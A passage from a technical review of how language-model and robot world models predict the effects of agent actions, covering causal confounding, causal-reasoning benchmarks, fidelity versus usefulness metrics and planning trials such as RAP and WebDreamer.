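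An agent doesn't normally receive the true graph, so Song and Cai also propose a method, CausalCompose, that infers it from the agent's own actions. It records which changes in other modules follow an action, checks their direction and delay, and keeps the links that pass. With more interventions, the F1 score of the recovered links (a measure that combines missed and false links, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0 to 0.889. If there are L true links, and a trial reveals a given link with probability at least r, the probability of missing any of them after N trials per link is at most

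L · exp(−N · r)

With ten links and r = 0.1, 53 trials per link bring this below 5%. The bound does not cover false links. In the version Song and Cai analyse, one matching response is enough to keep a link, so more trials also make it more likely that a coincidental match will keep a false one.

### Where causal structure did not help

Song and Cai then tested agents with different world models on two benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 text-based household tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

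| World model | ALFWorld | τ-bench, shop | τ-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence model | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Correlations | 35.1 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal model without interventions | not tested | 23.8 | 13.7 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

CausalCompose did best in every test, but the other results make it hard to attribute this to the causal graph. On ALFWorld, an agent with the true graph completed one more task than an agent with no world model. On the airline tasks, the agent with the true graph did worse than the one with the sequence model. The causal model without interventions had the lowest score in both τ-bench domains.

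How the agent received the information mattered at least as much. In a separate τ-bench comparison, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with an inferred one, although the graphs did not change. The complete method can also check an action's prerequisites, have the agent revise doubtful actions, and compare each prediction with the result. These steps could help an agent even if its predictions were not confounded. Song and Cai describe the results reported without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, and they did not control the amount of confounding in these benchmarks. The synthetic tests are therefore much better evidence for the theorem than the agent trials.

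### Supplying the meaning of an action

A model can also mispredict an action's effect without confounding, because it has not learned what the action does. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) isolates this problem in synthetic systems of 10 or 20 variables. At about half the steps in the training data, a randomly chosen variable was set to a random value, so no hidden factor could influence either choice.

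The planner receives six candidate actions and simulates each for three steps. It rejects any action predicted to push a safety variable past a limit, and does nothing if no candidate remains. The actions affect the safety variable through other variables, so the model has to predict indirect effects. Madapathi scores violations on a scale where a planner that knows the true system gets 0 and one that assumes actions have no effect gets 1. If those two planners violated the limit in 10% and 30% of cases, a score of 0.25 would mean violations in 15% of cases.

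The causal model has a small network for each variable and learns which other variables each network needs as input. When an action sets a variable, it replaces that variable's network. The baselines take the action as an additional input. They are a variational autoencoder (VAE), which uses a learned encoding of the state; a small Transformer; and a recurrent model in the style of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by acting inside their own world models.

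Madapathi also ran the models with a *do-wrapper*, a few lines of code around the model. The program asks for the next state with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the simulation from there. These are the scores for actions that set one variable, where lower is safer:

| Model | 10 variables | 10, with wrapper | 20 variables | 20, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
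| Causal, observed variables | 0.25 | same | 0.41 | same |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Dreamer-style | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Causal, learned latent factors | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

With 10 variables, the causal model scored 0.25 and the best baseline 0.31, but this difference is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. With 20 variables the difference is larger, 0.41 against 0.53, but it comes from only two systems. The causal model's advantage was clearest for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. For these actions, it scored 0.18 on the smaller systems and the best baseline 0.28. A model that has learned each variable's behaviour separately can combine what it has learned to predict the effects of a new action.

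The wrapper removed much of the baselines' disadvantage, and it requires no causal graph, only knowledge of which variables an action sets. The causal design did worse than every unwrapped baseline when it had to learn its own latent factors, because an action on learned factor 3 need not correspond to an action on real variable 3. A text agent whose state is a list of fields could use a similar wrapper, in which the program writes in the new value and the model predicts only the other fields, but this might not prevent self-delusion at the next step.

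Madapathi tested no language model. The paper also withdraws its earlier version's headline claim of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations compared with a Transformer. In that version, the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run. The task only required a model to know that a variable takes the value it is set to, and the dangerous values lay outside the range in the training data. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

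### Exam questions about causes

Researchers have mostly tested the causal knowledge of language models with written questions. CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, contains yes-or-no questions generated from formal causal models. Some ask about associations, such as whether students who drink more coffee have better test scores. Others ask about interventions, such as whether making students drink coffee would raise their scores, and about a third ask about counterfactuals. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), which used 10,112 of these questions, one version replaces the variable names with invented words so that a model cannot rely on prior knowledge about coffee.

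Early models did little better than guessing on the CLadder benchmark. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports original scores of 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4. It also tested five models on CLadder for "rung collapse", in which a model treats a question about an intervention as one about an association. The rate ranged from 31.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47.6% for GPT-5.4-nano.

Current reasoning models regularly score over 90%, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. Many of the intervention questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether imposing the treatment would raise that probability. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. This comparison is the observational prediction, so a model that confused observing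 a treatment with imposing it would still do very well on these questions.

Other checks support the same conclusion. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% from superficial features of the questions. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the causal graph, without which the questions have no determinate answer, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Four open models of different sizes scored between 52% and 64% before training on 16,000 examples and above 94% afterward. Models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions. Clarke and colleagues think the models have seen CLadder data in training, which is plausible but hard to confirm while the companies keep their training data private.

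Corr2Cause, another benchmark by Jin and colleagues, gives a model a list of correlations and asks whether a causal claim follows. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) cites an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100 for GPT-4. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters reached 92.0, but merely renaming the variables makes fine-tuned models fail. Reasoning models improved on GPT-4's score without fine-tuning, and *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports 66.3 for o3-mini and 64.6 for DeepSeek-R1.

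Roy and Parbhoo used models with no extra training and matched the fine-tuned score by having an ordinary program make the final judgement. The program keeps a list of possible causal graphs and prompts the model with narrow questions, such as whether variable 3 would change if someone set variable 1. It then raises the probability of the graphs that are consistent with the answer. If answers are right 80% of the time, each one multiplies by 4 the odds of a consistent graph relative to an inconsistent one.

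However, the model answers from a list of correlations without running an experiment, and the list can't always show which causal graph is true. In one of the paper's examples, variable 1 affects variable 2, which affects variable 3. The correlations would be the same if variable 2 affected both of the others. To tell which graph is true, someone would have to set variable 1 and check whether variable 2 changes.

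### Running experiments and forecasting their results

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in hidden causal worlds. On specific yes-or-no questions, when the agent could sample data or run interventions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one agent design. On harder causal questions and decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with its best design. It scored 49% on a larger set of such tasks when it had to answer without data. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests agents that analyse data, reports a pass rate of 96.1% for GPT-6, up from 81.0% for GPT-5.5.

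The models did much worse when they had to decide what to test. In the repair tasks of *ACED*, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has started to fail. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a fix. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal role of each control at random, so that the agent could not infer the answer from general knowledge. A solution counted only if it recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement and came with a sufficiently correct explanation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

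Misleading correlations were part of the difficulty. In some worlds, a hidden factor reverses the apparent effect of a control, so the right move looks harmful in the passive data. Claude Opus 5.5 found a working fix in 38% of these worlds and GPT-6 Astra in 56%. But once an agent of any kind had tried a fix that worked, it recommended that fix 95% of the time, so current models can use evidence from interventions when they have it.

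*CivWorldBench* comes closer to what a search asks of its world model. Eleven language models read a description of a strategy game and predicted how a change would affect it, such as more money in a treasury or a different attitude towards a neighbour. The researchers then ran the game from the same saved point with and without the change. They scored the predicted effects with

1 − Σ|predicted effect − real effect| / Σ|real effect|

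Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 units and the model predicts 25, the score is −0.5.

With a full view of the game, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all eleven scored below 0 on predicting their size. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. The scores were low mainly because the models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after irrelevant placebo edits as after real ones. GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities in the unchanged game but was among the weaker models at predicting the direction of a change.

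In a search, this kind of overreaction could make one branch look better than another because of a detail that has no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 on its own to +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. It then responded far more to real edits than to placebos, so it could evidently use a written account of how the game works. The experiment does not separate self-delusion from other causes of error, because the researchers chose the edits and the models only had to predict their effects.

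### Robot models that expect success

A related fault appears in robot world models that predict video and task success rather than text. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found widespread *optimism bias*, the tendency to predict success after an action that should fail, among 12 model configurations. It attributes the bias to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. If nearly every recorded attempt to pick up a cup succeeds, a model can predict success from the opening scene while making little use of the action.

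Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this explanation by changing the training data. They took successful demonstrations in a simulator, altered the actions from some point on (for example, by releasing an object too early), and ran the altered sequences. On 484 altered sequences that failed when run, a model further trained on the standard data predicted success 80% of the time. Four models that also learned from altered sequences and their actual outcomes predicted success between 30% and 43% of the time. In tests on a physical robot arm, the rate of wrongly predicted success fell from 90% to 33%.

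The type of failure in the training data strongly affected how well the model distinguished successful actions from failing ones. Xu and colleagues compared altered demonstrations with failures from the robot's ordinary attempts, keeping the number of failures per task equal. The model rated successful actions an average of 0.124 higher than failing ones after training on altered demonstrations, compared with 0.014 higher after training on ordinary failures. An altered demonstration has the same starting point as a successful one, so the different outcome has to come from the action.

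A less optimistic model can be less accurate about actions that succeed. In the main simulated test, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly expected to fail rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successful ones. The robots did not complete more tasks with the altered sequences, averaging 96.6% success compared with 96.8% under the standard training. A lack of failures in the training data is a different cause of optimism from a hidden confounder, and the result cannot be applied to language models because their training text contains plenty of complaints and bug reports.

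### From artificial worlds to deployed agents

Experiments in artificial worlds establish that self-delusion exists and what causes it, because the experimenter can remove the cause and see whether the error disappears. Song and Cai's sequence model was almost as accurate as the causal one when γ was zero. The padlock model lost most of its false confidence when its training records included real outcomes.

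But the experimenter also decides how strong the cause is. A padlock with one unknown digit would have produced a much smaller error than one with five. Nobody has measured γ for a shopping site or a customer-service log, so the 379-fold increase in the synthetic system can't be used to estimate the error of a deployed agent. The experiments with large language models don't provide this measurement either, because none of them controlled what the people who produced the training text knew when they acted.

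## How accurate the predictions are when tested against real environments

A tree search needs a prediction for every action it evaluates, including actions that the agent in the training data would rarely take. The usual way to measure accuracy is to compare the model's predictions with held-out records from that agent. If these rare actions make up 1% of the recorded steps, a model can mispredict all of them and still score 99%.

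*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports the first quantitative test of this kind on text games. The researchers followed the ideal solution of each of 31 games and recorded the result of every valid action up to one step off that path. GPT-4 received the complete state and usually the rules. When an action changed something, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, ten consecutive predictions would all be correct about 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 was better at predicting the direct effect of an action, such as a tap turning on (up to 77.1%), than what the environment then did by itself, such as a cup filling with water (up to 49.7%).

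These scores combine actions on and off the ideal path, so they show that GPT-4 was a poor simulator but not whether actions off that path were harder to predict. An overall score can also rise mainly because the model gets better at cases where the action changes nothing. On the same dataset, *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy by 34.7 percentage points in those cases, but by only 8.9 points where the action changed something.

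### Prompted and fine-tuned models in five environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained world models by fine-tuning two small open models to predict an environment's next response. They tested the models in five text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (generated adventure games), WebShop (an imitation store) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools). For training, they recorded GPT-4o on 40,000 runs in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, including failed runs. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing pairs of calls and responses.

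The scoring method was *exact match*, which counts a prediction as correct only if the entire next state and the task-success signal both match the real ones. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
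| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

Some of the advantage of fine-tuning probably comes from learning the expected wording. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 13% on SciWorld and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 41%, but GPT-5 is unlikely to know less about the effects of actions such as heating water. In TextWorld, several descriptions can fit the same state, and exact-match scoring accepts only one. A fine-tuned model has seen thousands of examples of the expected phrasing, so the table overstates how much more it knows about the effects of actions.

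### Replaying simulated plans in the real environment

Exact match tests one step at a time, starting from a real history. To test whole runs, Li and colleagues had agents attempt tasks in the real environment and also inside the world model, where every response is a prediction. They then replayed the actions from the simulated runs in the real environment and calculated a *consistency ratio*:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent acting in the real environment

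In WebShop, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4% of tasks when it acted in the real store and in 16.5% when actions it had chosen in the simulation were replayed there, a ratio of 0.56. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for the fine-tuned Qwen model was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. WebShop is difficult mainly because the model has to invent search results from a catalogue it cannot see. When the simulation started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

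Replaying a plan in the real environment tests an intervention, because a program sets the actions from outside. This is an advantage over testing on held-out records. However, replay tests only the plan that the agent chose, and it measures only whether the task succeeded.

The ratio also compares totals, so it can hide large differences in which tasks are solved. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, tested the same WebShop world model with another agent, Qwen3-8B. The agent solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real store, and its replayed plans solved 24, for a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks were solved both ways. They therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in the real environment that the replayed plans also solve, which here is 10/29, or 0.34.

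### When a different agent acts

The results in TextWorld depended on which agent was acting. For GPT-4o, which had produced the training data, the ratio of replayed to real success was 0.98. GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of the real games and 100% of the simulated ones, but only 69% of its simulated plans worked when replayed in the real games, for a ratio of 0.71. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B also solved 97% of the real games, nearly as many as GPT-4o, but only 49% of its simulated plans worked. It presumably solves the games with different actions than GPT-4o would choose.

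Most of these errors made the game too easy. The tiny model Qwen3-0.6B solved none of 200 real TextWorld games, but the world model marked 85 of them as solved. GPT-4o solves almost every game in TextWorld, so its records contain few failures for a world model to learn from. Simulated users can also be too lenient. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants, in which many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving.

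To find out whether more varied data would help, Li and colleagues trained two world models for SciWorld on 4,000 runs each. One used only GPT-4o's runs, while the other used 1,000 runs each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then tested both with four agents that had supplied no data:

| Agent | Success in the real environment | Ratio, GPT-4o data | Ratio, data from four agents |
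|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Li and colleagues conclude that varied data matter, citing the large improvement for GPT-4o-mini. But that agent succeeds so rarely that a few games can change its ratio a lot. Its replayed plans succeeded in 6.2% of about 200 games with the first world model and 10.3% with the second, or roughly 12 games compared with 20. Each additional success adds about 0.04 to the ratio. If the two results were independent samples, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Across the four agents in the table, average replay success went from 33.3% to 33.7%. For the four agents that supplied the data, the average ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

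A hidden confounder is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o chose its actions based on the game's text, which the world model also receives. GPT-4o also wrote private reasoning, but it based this on the same text, so it could not reveal what was in a closed drawer.

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model receives a description of the full initial state, including things that GPT-4o could not see. The description may be incomplete, since an example in the paper repeats the bathroom's contents under the headings for the kitchen and the living room. But a fact that neither GPT-4o nor the world model knows does not confound the prediction, as Yang and colleagues proved for robots. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes a similar point about recorded driving.

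Thin coverage fits the results better than confounding does. GPT-4o-mini probably takes actions that GPT-4o rarely tried, so a model trained on GPT-4o's runs has few examples of their effects. When Li and colleagues used 40,000 runs from GPT-4o instead of 4,000, GPT-4o-mini's ratio in SciWorld rose from 0.49 to 0.70. GPT-4o's choices were partly random, so a larger sample contains more of its unusual actions, but more runs from the same agent would not have removed confounding. However, this comparison also rests on few successes, and the TextWorld evidence that changing agents causes errors is stronger than the SciWorld evidence that mixing agents fixes them.

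In a later experiment, *How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) varied the actions in the training data more directly. The data came from an agent that took exploratory actions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its steps and otherwise tried to complete the task. Agents that planned with the fine-tuned world models earned the most reward when 75% of the training actions were exploratory, and the least at 0% and 100%. This supports the coverage explanation, although the experiment measured the agents' rewards and not the accuracy of predictions for unusual actions.

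### Why similar text can mislead an agent

Suppose an agent is shopping for a blue shirt, and the world model predicts the search page almost perfectly but leaves out that shirt. This prediction is much worse for the agent than one that includes the shirt but omits several other products, because the agent can't plan to click on a product missing from the predicted page. The prediction without the shirt would still score higher on most measures of textual similarity.

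Huang and colleagues tested several measures on states edited to remove either the target or irrelevant content. Word overlap wrongly scored states without the target higher (0.96) than states without irrelevant content (0.80). GPT-4o, acting as a judge, made the same mistake, with scores of 0.82 and 0.47. Exact match scored both kinds of state 0.

Their alternative, *behaviour consistency*, asks whether the predicted state would lead an agent to act as it would in the real one. A separate language model, which they call the reference agent, calculates the probability of the next action in the log after each version of the state. If ℓ is the average log probability per token of that action, the score is

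exp(−|ℓ(predicted state) − ℓ(real state)|)

If the average probability of the right action is 0.5 with the real page and 0.05 with the predicted page, the behaviour consistency score is 0.1. The score is the same if the two probabilities are swapped, so a predicted page also scores low when it makes the right action much more likely than the real page does. In the test with edited states, states with the target removed scored 0.10, and states with irrelevant content removed scored 0.76.

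Further training on this score raised the pairwise ratio in WebShop from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o. In TextWorld, the world model wrongly counted 85 games as solved by Qwen3-0.6B before this training and 19 after it. The improvements were smaller in several other settings. Huang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

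The score still depends entirely on logged actions. It is based on a state that followed one of GPT-4o's actions and the probability of the action GPT-4o took next. A search also needs predictions for the four or five other actions GPT-4o could have taken, and a world model can get a perfect score even if all of those predictions are wrong.

### Accurate predictions and useful predictions

Even a measure that covered every action would have to give more weight to the errors that affect decisions. Ashok and colleagues compared the fidelity of predictions with their usefulness in five environments. Their agent uses shallow lookahead, rating the predicted results of up to five candidate actions. They defined usefulness as the agent's reward divided by the reward it would earn with perfect predictions. They had a language model score fidelity from 1 to 10.

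Fine-tuning gave more useful world models than retrieval in 15 of 20 combinations of model and environment. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds similar past transitions to its prompt. In TextWorld and in Sotopia, a set of simulated negotiations, retrieval had higher average fidelity but was less useful. The evidence from TextWorld is weak because the average fidelity scores were nearly equal, at 4.59 and 4.57. Mistral-7B is a clearer example in TextWorld. Compared with using no examples or training, fine-tuning raised its fidelity from 3.45 to 4.10 but lowered its usefulness from 0.63 to 0.57. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern, while the largest improved on both measures.

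*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests how prediction errors affect an agent in a small grid world, where it has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The others include the position of a wandering object. The researchers took a perfect simulator and added random errors to chosen numbers. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose added errors were all in the irrelevant numbers, but only 37% of the time with the model whose added errors were mostly in the relevant ones.

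Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, while error in the relevant numbers had a correlation of −0.84. Searching further ahead made the relevant errors more harmful because they accumulated along each branch. But most of these models had artificial errors. Among the seven that learned from data, neither measure reliably predicted success, and the model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time.

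Good average accuracy can also hide errors in predicting a rare but essential event. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. The model predicted most things well, but after a pickup it gave "carrying the key" a value of 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The planner therefore never found a route through the door and succeeded in 0% of trials. Choosing actions at random removes confounding, but it does not ensure that the data include the rare events that a task depends on.

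### Tests of more recent models

*Qwen-AgentWorld* tested more recent models on 2,170 predictions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, software engineering and phone apps. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. Training as a world model had raised the Qwen model's score from 54.7. Every model did worst on web search, where the highest score was 37.8. Predicting search results requires current facts that the action and the history before it often don't contain.

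These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. The judge requires the result of a calculation to be exact, but the contents of a file that existed before the run only have to be plausible. This is reasonable for a simulator used in training, which can't predict what is in someone's files. But a planner choosing between two files needs their real contents, because a plausible guess could lead it to the wrong one.

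All the test actions came from capable agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 in the text environments, so the benchmark contains few of the poor choices that a search has to recognise and reject. The training data may have a similar gap. For web pages, phones and desktops, the developers removed steps that produced no visible change, because slow systems had caused most of them and the model might otherwise learn to copy the previous page. But some clicks really do nothing, and a model that has seen few of them may predict that they make progress.

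OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. CivWorldBench includes some of them in its strategy-game tests, but those tests score predictions about edits to the game rather than about the actions an agent could take.

### Comparing two actions from the same state

The shop described earlier refuses to delete accounts with unpaid invoices. A model trained on its logs predicts an error after 4.8% of clicks on "Delete account". If a developer tests the model on held-out logs, about 4.8% of those clicks will also produce an error, so the model will appear well calibrated. If the developer instead copies 400 randomly chosen accounts and has a program click the button in each one, about 80 clicks will produce an error, although the model predicted 19. The developer could not detect this mistake with the held-out logs because those clicks came from the same customers, who knew whether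 they owed money when they decided to click.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, use a similar comparison for models that control simulated objects from images. They restore a simulator to a saved state, run one action, restore the state again and run another. As an approximation, suppose the outcome y is the sum of a part that depends on the state s, a part that depends on the action a, and noise ε:

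y = u(s) + B·a + ε

For two actions a and a′ from the same state, the difference is

y − y′ = B·(a − a′) + (ε − ε′)

The term u(s) has disappeared, so nothing about the starting state can be mistaken for an effect of the action. Ordinary logs lack the pairs of outcomes needed to remove this term. In three control tasks, models trained only on logs predicted the effect of changing an action no better than a constant guess. In one experiment, adding 1,024 pairs to the training data improved planning more than adding 1.2 million ordinary steps.

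The same comparison could test a language model in any text environment that can restore a saved state. From each state, a program would randomly pick actions from all those a search might consider, run each one, and compare the real differences between their outcomes with the predicted differences. Researchers would report errors separately for actions the training agent took often and actions it took rarely. Errors limited to rare actions would suggest that the training data covered those actions too thinly, especially if more data from the same agent reduced the errors. Errors that persisted for common actions but disappeared once the prompt included a previously hidden fact would suggest confounding. The Atari test by Dong and colleagues already works similarly, but it checks programs written by a language model, not the model's own text predictions.

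The saved states also need to include rare turning points, such as the moment before the agent picks up the key, and hidden facts need to be as common in them as they will be in actual use. If none of the shop's test accounts had an unpaid invoice, even a perfectly randomised test would miss the prediction errors that unpaid invoices cause.

On a live website, researchers could instead assign actions at random across many similar cases, for example by clicking the button for half of the test accounts and using the help form for the rest. This would still measure each action's average effect, but it would take more cases because differences between accounts no longer cancel out. It would also carry out real deletions.

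Neither design necessarily reveals the strict counterfactual. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains that even a perfect model of ordinary records cannot determine it. A search that ranks actions by their average results doesn't need the strict counterfactual.

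## What trials of whole agents found

Accurate predictions are useful to an agent only if they help it complete more tasks. To test whether they do, researchers compare an agent that searches over predicted outcomes with a similar agent that does not. Success rates also depend on which actions an agent proposes, how it scores the results and how long it may search, so a difference in success rate can have causes other than the predictions.

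### Planning in Blocksworld

In 2023, Hao and colleagues tested RAP on 201 Blocksworld puzzles with LLaMA-33B, a weak model by current standards. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves needed.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan written directly | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
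| GPT-4, one plan written directly | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100 | 88 | 42 |

With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of all the puzzles, compared with about 48% for GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one RAP used. More attempts alone don't explain the gain, because ten directly written plans rarely included a correct one.

However, Blocksworld is an easy case for a world model. The program supplied the legal moves, while the models that wrote plans directly could propose illegal ones. Part of the reward compared the predicted state with the goal. The prompt also described the whole state, so confounding was very unlikely. The trial shows that a language model could track a few blocks well enough for a search to use its predictions, but it provides no evidence about tasks with hidden facts.

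Some of the remaining failures came from too little search. Doubling the iterations raised the success rate on six-move puzzles from 26% to 42%, with the same model making the predictions. In a later test with Llama-2 70B and ten iterations, RAP solved every two-move puzzle but only 32% of twelve-move puzzles, even though the worked examples matched the length of each puzzle. That test doesn't show how many of the failures came from wrong predictions.

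The advantage was also smaller on maths problems, which have no outside environment to predict. RAP answered 48.6% correctly with ten iterations, while choosing the most common of ten directly written answers was correct 46.8% of the time.

### Simulated clicks on websites

The WebDreamer agent of Gu and colleagues works on real web pages, where a program cannot calculate the result of a click from a list of rules. At each page it goes through five steps:

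1. GPT-4o receives a screenshot and proposes several actions. On a shopping site, these might be to click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box.
2. A second query removes candidates that are unlikely to help.
3. For each remaining action, a world model writes a short description of what would change on the page.
4. GPT-4o rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the ratings over several simulations.
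5. The program carries out the action with the highest average on the real site, reads the new page and starts again.

Each cycle starts from a real page, so a wrong prediction can cause a bad click but does not become the starting point for the next decision. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks. The first uses copies of websites that researchers can reset, and the other two use live sites.

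| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Predictions from GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Predictions from Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Predictions from Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Predictions from Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Search with real clicks | 26.2 | not tested | not tested |

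On VisualWebArena, using GPT-4o to predict the results of clicks improved performance about 70% as much as trying the clicks on the real site. WebDreamer, the agent that used predictions, took about 3 minutes on a shopping task, compared with 13 minutes for the search with real clicks. The two agents used different search methods, so the 2.6-point gap between them is only a rough measure of how much prediction errors hurt performance.

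The increase from 17.6% to 23.6% is only 14 more tasks, and a breakdown by website in the same paper gives 23.2%, or one task fewer. If the runs were independent samples, none of the three improvements with GPT-4o would reach two standard errors, but together they add 30 tasks out of 437, about 2.4 standard errors. The survey by Li and colleagues describes two other web agents that benefited from the same pattern of proposing, simulating and scoring.

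An agent might also do better because it compares several candidates before acting. To check this, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scoring model rate each candidate action directly. This version did slightly better than the agent without planning but much worse than the full WebDreamer, so the predicted text helped. The comparison covered only the shopping tasks, where the full agent solved about eight more tasks than the agent without planning. It also doesn't show that the predictions had to be accurate, because even a wrong description of the next page gives the scoring model more to reason about.

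### A world model trained on random clicks

Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned on 3.1 million interactions from 1.2 million web addresses. A program took largely random actions on these pages, and 84% of the actions were clicks. A larger model then compared screenshots from before and after each action and described the change.

As the box example showed, random actions carry no information about hidden facts. This program's actions were not completely random, since it favoured clicks and elements that had just appeared, such as the items in a newly opened menu. But these preferences depended on the pages it had visited, and it had no private knowledge, unlike a customer who knows they have an unpaid invoice.

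Training raised the success rate by 4.0 to 4.8 points over the original 7B model on the three benchmarks. Removing confounding may have contributed to this gain, but the gain is not evidence that it did, because no comparison model learned from the same number of human clicks. Dreamer-7B also learned to write shorter descriptions of the changes that mattered, whereas GPT-4o tended to predict irrelevant details, such as changes to the web address. The researchers discarded failed interactions, which may have left the model with too few examples of clicks that do not work.

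Gu and colleagues used a separate test to select the best version of their model during training. It had 141 page states, each with one correct action and at least one wrong one. A model passed a state if it scored the correct action at least as high as every wrong one. Dreamer-7B passed 83.0% of the states and GPT-4o passed 80.9%. Because ties counted as passes, a world model that predicted complete success after every action would have scored 100%. The test therefore cannot detect overly optimistic predictions, which became the most important fault when the agent looked further ahead.

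### Why looking further ahead did worse

In principle, an agent that simulates more steps can recognise a promising page that does not immediately complete the task. Gu and colleagues tested this on Online-Mind2Web by having GPT-4o simulate one, two or three steps. All three versions did better than the agent without planning, but the two-step and three-step versions did worse than the one-step version.

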